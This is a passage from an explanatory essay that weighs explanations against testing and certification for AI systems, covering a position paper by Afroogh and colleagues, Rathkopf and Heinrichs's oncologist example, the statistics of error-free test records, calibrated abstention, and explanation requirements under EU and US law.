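Ghassemi is also one of 49 contributors to the position paper by Afroogh and colleagues, which makes the broadest case for replacing explanation with testing. The paper measures success by users' trust, as DARPA did, and argues that post-hoc explanations of complex models are the wrong way to earn that trust. Its own example from medicine is acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

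The paper argues that an explanation faithful to a large network would overwhelm users, while one simple enough to follow would mislead them. It also argues that explanations describe patterns inside a model, but readers mistake them for causes in the world. It cites a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It cites the fall in clinicians' accuracy when they used a biased model with heatmaps, but their accuracy fell at least as far without the heatmaps, so the explanations did not cause the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, yet they still failed to prevent the harm.

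In the paper's most ambitious argument, Afroogh and colleagues extend their dilemma about stand-in models such as LIME's weighted sum. They argue that if the stand-in does not match the black box completely, someone needs a third model to explain how the first two are related. The third model faces the same problem and requires a fourth, and so on without end. They compare this to Russell's paradox in set theory.

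However, the regress does not have to start, because a stand-in can be incomplete and still be readable without another model to explain it. Users need to know where it matches the black box closely enough for their purpose, and researchers can measure that by running both on the same inputs. Similarly, a city map leaves out most of the city, but people can check it against the streets without drawing a second map. The argument also does not apply to counterfactual explanations, which use no stand-in and show what the original model outputs for a changed input.

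Deciding how to judge explanations is also difficult. Afroogh and colleagues list cases in which explanations reduced trust as evidence that explanations backfire, but they acknowledge that lower trust can be a success when an explanation alerts users to a system's limitations. If the goal is appropriate trust, lower trust counts against explanations only when the system deserved more trust than it got.

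The paper proposes replacing explanations with standard tests for each field, expert panels, certificates that document performance under controlled conditions, and audit trails that record accuracy over time. People without technical knowledge would rely on outputs that experts had verified, much as patients take prescriptions from a doctor they trust. For AI agents, which choose which tools to use and in what order, the paper recommends tamper-resistant logs and rules that the software enforces while the agent runs.

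This proposal combines two safeguards: certifying a system in advance and having experts verify its individual outputs. Only the first resembles drug approval, because a pharmacist does not check whether each tablet has worked. Experts who verify outputs must still tell right ones from wrong ones, as any other user must, and the radiologists who accepted more wrong predictions with heatmaps were experts. Afroogh and colleagues also acknowledge that expert review could create bottlenecks, introduce the biases of a discipline, and let powerful interests control who gets certified.

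### An oncologist and a more accurate model

Rathkopf and Heinrichs raise a different objection, which applies even to a model that has passed every test. They imagine an oncologist who has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a model that has been right in 990. The oncologist judges a cancer patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the model classifies her as ineligible. According to reliabilism, the general theory behind Durán and Jongsma's view, the belief that comes from the more reliable process is better justified, so the model should prevail.

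When the oncologist and the model disagree, their records alone favour the model less strongly than they seem to. Suppose their errors are independent. The model is right and the oncologist wrong in 0.99 × 0.05, or 4.95 per cent, of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 per cent. The model is therefore right in about 84 per cent of disagreements. That still favours the model, but it gives the oncologist much more reason to look again than 99 per cent accuracy would suggest.

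Rathkopf and Heinrichs object to judging a model only by how many errors it makes. They follow Humphreys, who thinks that if someone calls a cube a hippopotamus, however rarely, it should shake our confidence in their other judgements about cubes. People can usually ignore the kind and size of a human expert's errors because they make similar errors themselves and know roughly what to expect. A model does not share this background, so its users have to consider the kind and size of its errors explicitly.

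The oncologist example is an imperfect illustration of this point because eligibility for chemotherapy is a yes-or-no question, which leaves little room for a radical error. The objection is stronger when a model chooses among hundreds of diagnoses or writes a free-text treatment plan. In those cases, ten errors could do more harm than fifty if they were bizarre enough and nobody caught them.

### A limit on strangeness

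Humphreys suggests amending reliabilism so that a model counts as reliable only if none of its errors is too strange. Scientists in the field would judge how similar different answers are, and their judgements would define a distance between answers. They would also choose a threshold, δ. The requirement is then that

there is no input X for which the distance between g(X) and an accurate answer is greater than δ

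where g(X) is the model's output. A hippopotamus is presumably much farther from a cube than a box is, so a model that calls a cube a box might pass while Roger would fail. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a practical version of this rule, under which hospitals could use only models that meet the limit.

They have two objections. The first is that nobody can know that a model meets the limit, because the limit covers every possible input and testers can try only some. At best, testers can report that they have not yet seen an error beyond δ, as careful developers already do. The second is that a strict limit would probably exclude some strange but accurate models in favour of less accurate ones with more familiar errors, so patients might suffer more errors in total.

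The first objection is right about certainty, but users seldom need it. A more realistic requirement would limit how often strange errors occur under stated conditions, and testing can provide evidence about whether a model meets that limit.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent. The probability that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

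(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 test cases without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 cases in a row without a failure.

The same rule applies to strange errors alone. Even if all ten of the model's errors in the oncology example were ordinary, its rate of strange errors could be as high as three in 1,000 cases. At that rate, if the model also makes ten ordinary errors per 1,000 cases and the oncologist makes fifty, the model would be the worse choice only if a strange error did more than 13 times as much harm as an ordinary one (40 ÷ 3). That is possible if an ordinary error delays treatment and a strange one kills the patient. A hospital therefore needs to estimate how much harm each kind of error does as well as how often it occurs.

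The limit holds only for cases drawn from the same conditions as the test. A clean record at one hospital does not establish a limit on the failure rate at another, and a clean record on ordinary photographs does not establish one for photographs that an attacker has altered. The limit can also be very high for small groups. If only 20 of the 1,000 test patients have asthma, the upper limit for patients with asthma is about 14 per cent. After a substantial update, testers need new evidence.

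Testers can also miss a model's reliance on a shortcut while the shortcut still works. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded variables. A visit from a priest was one of the strong predictors. Using this clue improved the model's results in tests on records from the same hospital. But if the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the predictions could become wrong even though the patients' health had not changed. Monitoring would reveal the problem only after some bad predictions, whereas developers could spot it in advance from a list of the model's strongest predictors.

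*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues from the similar case of asthma and pneumonia. Both cases support inspecting a model before anyone uses it, and inspection can guide testing. For example, someone who has seen that a model uses priests' visits can test it on patients from a hospital that does not record those visits.

### Explanations and strange errors

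It is less clear that explanations would help users with strange errors. If nobody can systematically anticipate such errors, as Rathkopf and Heinrichs hold, users cannot get a warning in advance, but they might still catch an error when it happens.

A user who knows the subject can spot a radical error, such as a cube labeled "hippopotamus", without a heatmap or other explanation. Explanations would be more useful when the user cannot judge the answer, as with a rare disease, because a bizarre reason might arouse suspicion where the diagnosis did not. But by definition, the cause of a strange error is something people overlook or consider irrelevant. A faithful explanation of why the panda was classified as a gibbon would point to faint differences spread over the whole picture, which would tell most people very little.

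In the study of biased models, clinicians still followed the model when the heatmaps pointed to bone density, which gives little reason for optimism even when the cause of an error is visible. They may have read the highlighted area as a place to look for disease. A plain warning that the model was relying on the patient's age might have worked better, but someone would first have had to discover the fault.

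### Probabilities and abstention

A model can also help users decide when to rely on it by outputting the probability that each answer is right. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers given a probability of 80 per cent are correct. Users can then rely on high-probability answers and check low-probability ones without knowing how the model reached them.

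The system can also abstain from answering when its confidence is low. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases. It is right on 98 per cent of the 800 it is most confident about and 60 per cent of the other 200, or 904 in total. A doctor working alone gets 850 right. If the model answers only the 800 and the doctor handles the rest with the same 85 per cent accuracy, together they get 784 + 170 = 954 right. The remaining cases are probably harder for the doctor too, but the arrangement beats the model alone as long as the doctor gets more than 60 per cent of them right.

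Probabilities were at least as useful to people as explanations in the experiments with beer reviews and visual puzzles, but less useful in the experiment with ChatGPT-5 and logic questions.

Probabilities can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs because developers usually calibrate them on familiar data. The network that misread altered digits assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so it would rarely have abstained. A separate check for unusual inputs can help in some of these cases, as the note about the odd apartment did, but it will miss problem inputs that resemble familiar data.

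The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this kind of restraint in its four principles of explainable AI, published in 2021. Under the first three, a system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the outputs. Under the fourth, called knowledge limits, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. The principles are voluntary, and a system can meet the fourth without explaining any prediction.

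### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires both testing and explanation. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of these rules in July 2026.

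| Article | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Suppliers make systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the outputs, and state their accuracy and known risks | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | People can oversee a system, override its outputs and stop it | The same dates |
| 86 | People affected by certain decisions can get an explanation | 2 August 2026 |

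Much of the information Article 13 requires comes from tests, and the article does not prescribe any method of explanation. Article 14 requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiments with clinicians suggest that awareness and a heatmap may not be enough to overcome this bias.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to Annex III uses, so it does not cover most diagnostic devices. It also does not clearly require an account of the model's internal workings. A bank might satisfy it by explaining that a credit score was decisive and identifying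 the facts that lowered it.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. The 2026 amendments do not mention Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates. But the amendments postpone the rule that defines high-risk systems. The European Union has also largely exempted systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

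Certification is also behind schedule. The Act presumes that a system complies if it meets official European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026. They published a quality management standard for high-risk systems in October 2026 and were still working on the other standards for those systems. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, so a company that sells software for screening job applicants can assess its own product.

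### Reasons to explain a reliable model

Afroogh and colleagues write that a system that was always right would need no explanations in practice. This may be true for someone deciding whether to rely on the system. But an applicant whom a bank has correctly refused may still want to know what to change before applying again.

People also need explanations to contest decisions. Suppose a lender's model is right for 99 per cent of applicants, but it refuses someone because their file lists the bankruptcy of another person with the same name. The model's test record doesn't help this applicant. If the lender reports that the bankruptcy was the main reason, the applicant can show that it was someone else's. The explanation has to be correct for this purpose, but it doesn't have to change anyone's trust in the model.

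Under US credit rules, a lender giving its reasons for refusing an applicant can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, however well the lender has validated that score.

European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. Lawyers long disputed whether this was a right to an explanation, because the law uses that phrase only in its non-binding introduction. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the right includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court said that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. This is close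 to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 that a right to an explanation may do little for people harmed by an algorithm. Most of these people want a better decision, and few have the time or knowledge to pursue a complaint. An auditor who compares a lender's decisions across thousands of applicants can find discrimination that no single applicant could see. But such an audit may miss an error in one applicant's file, such as a bankruptcy that belongs to someone else.

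Even a good explanation may not identify anyone to blame. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that engineers are not culpable for a strange error that nobody could have foreseen, although they are responsible for testing thoroughly and for taking into account that such errors occur. They suggest that patients may need to hear about this risk before they consent to AI in their treatment, and recommend exploring compensation that does not depend on finding someone at fault.
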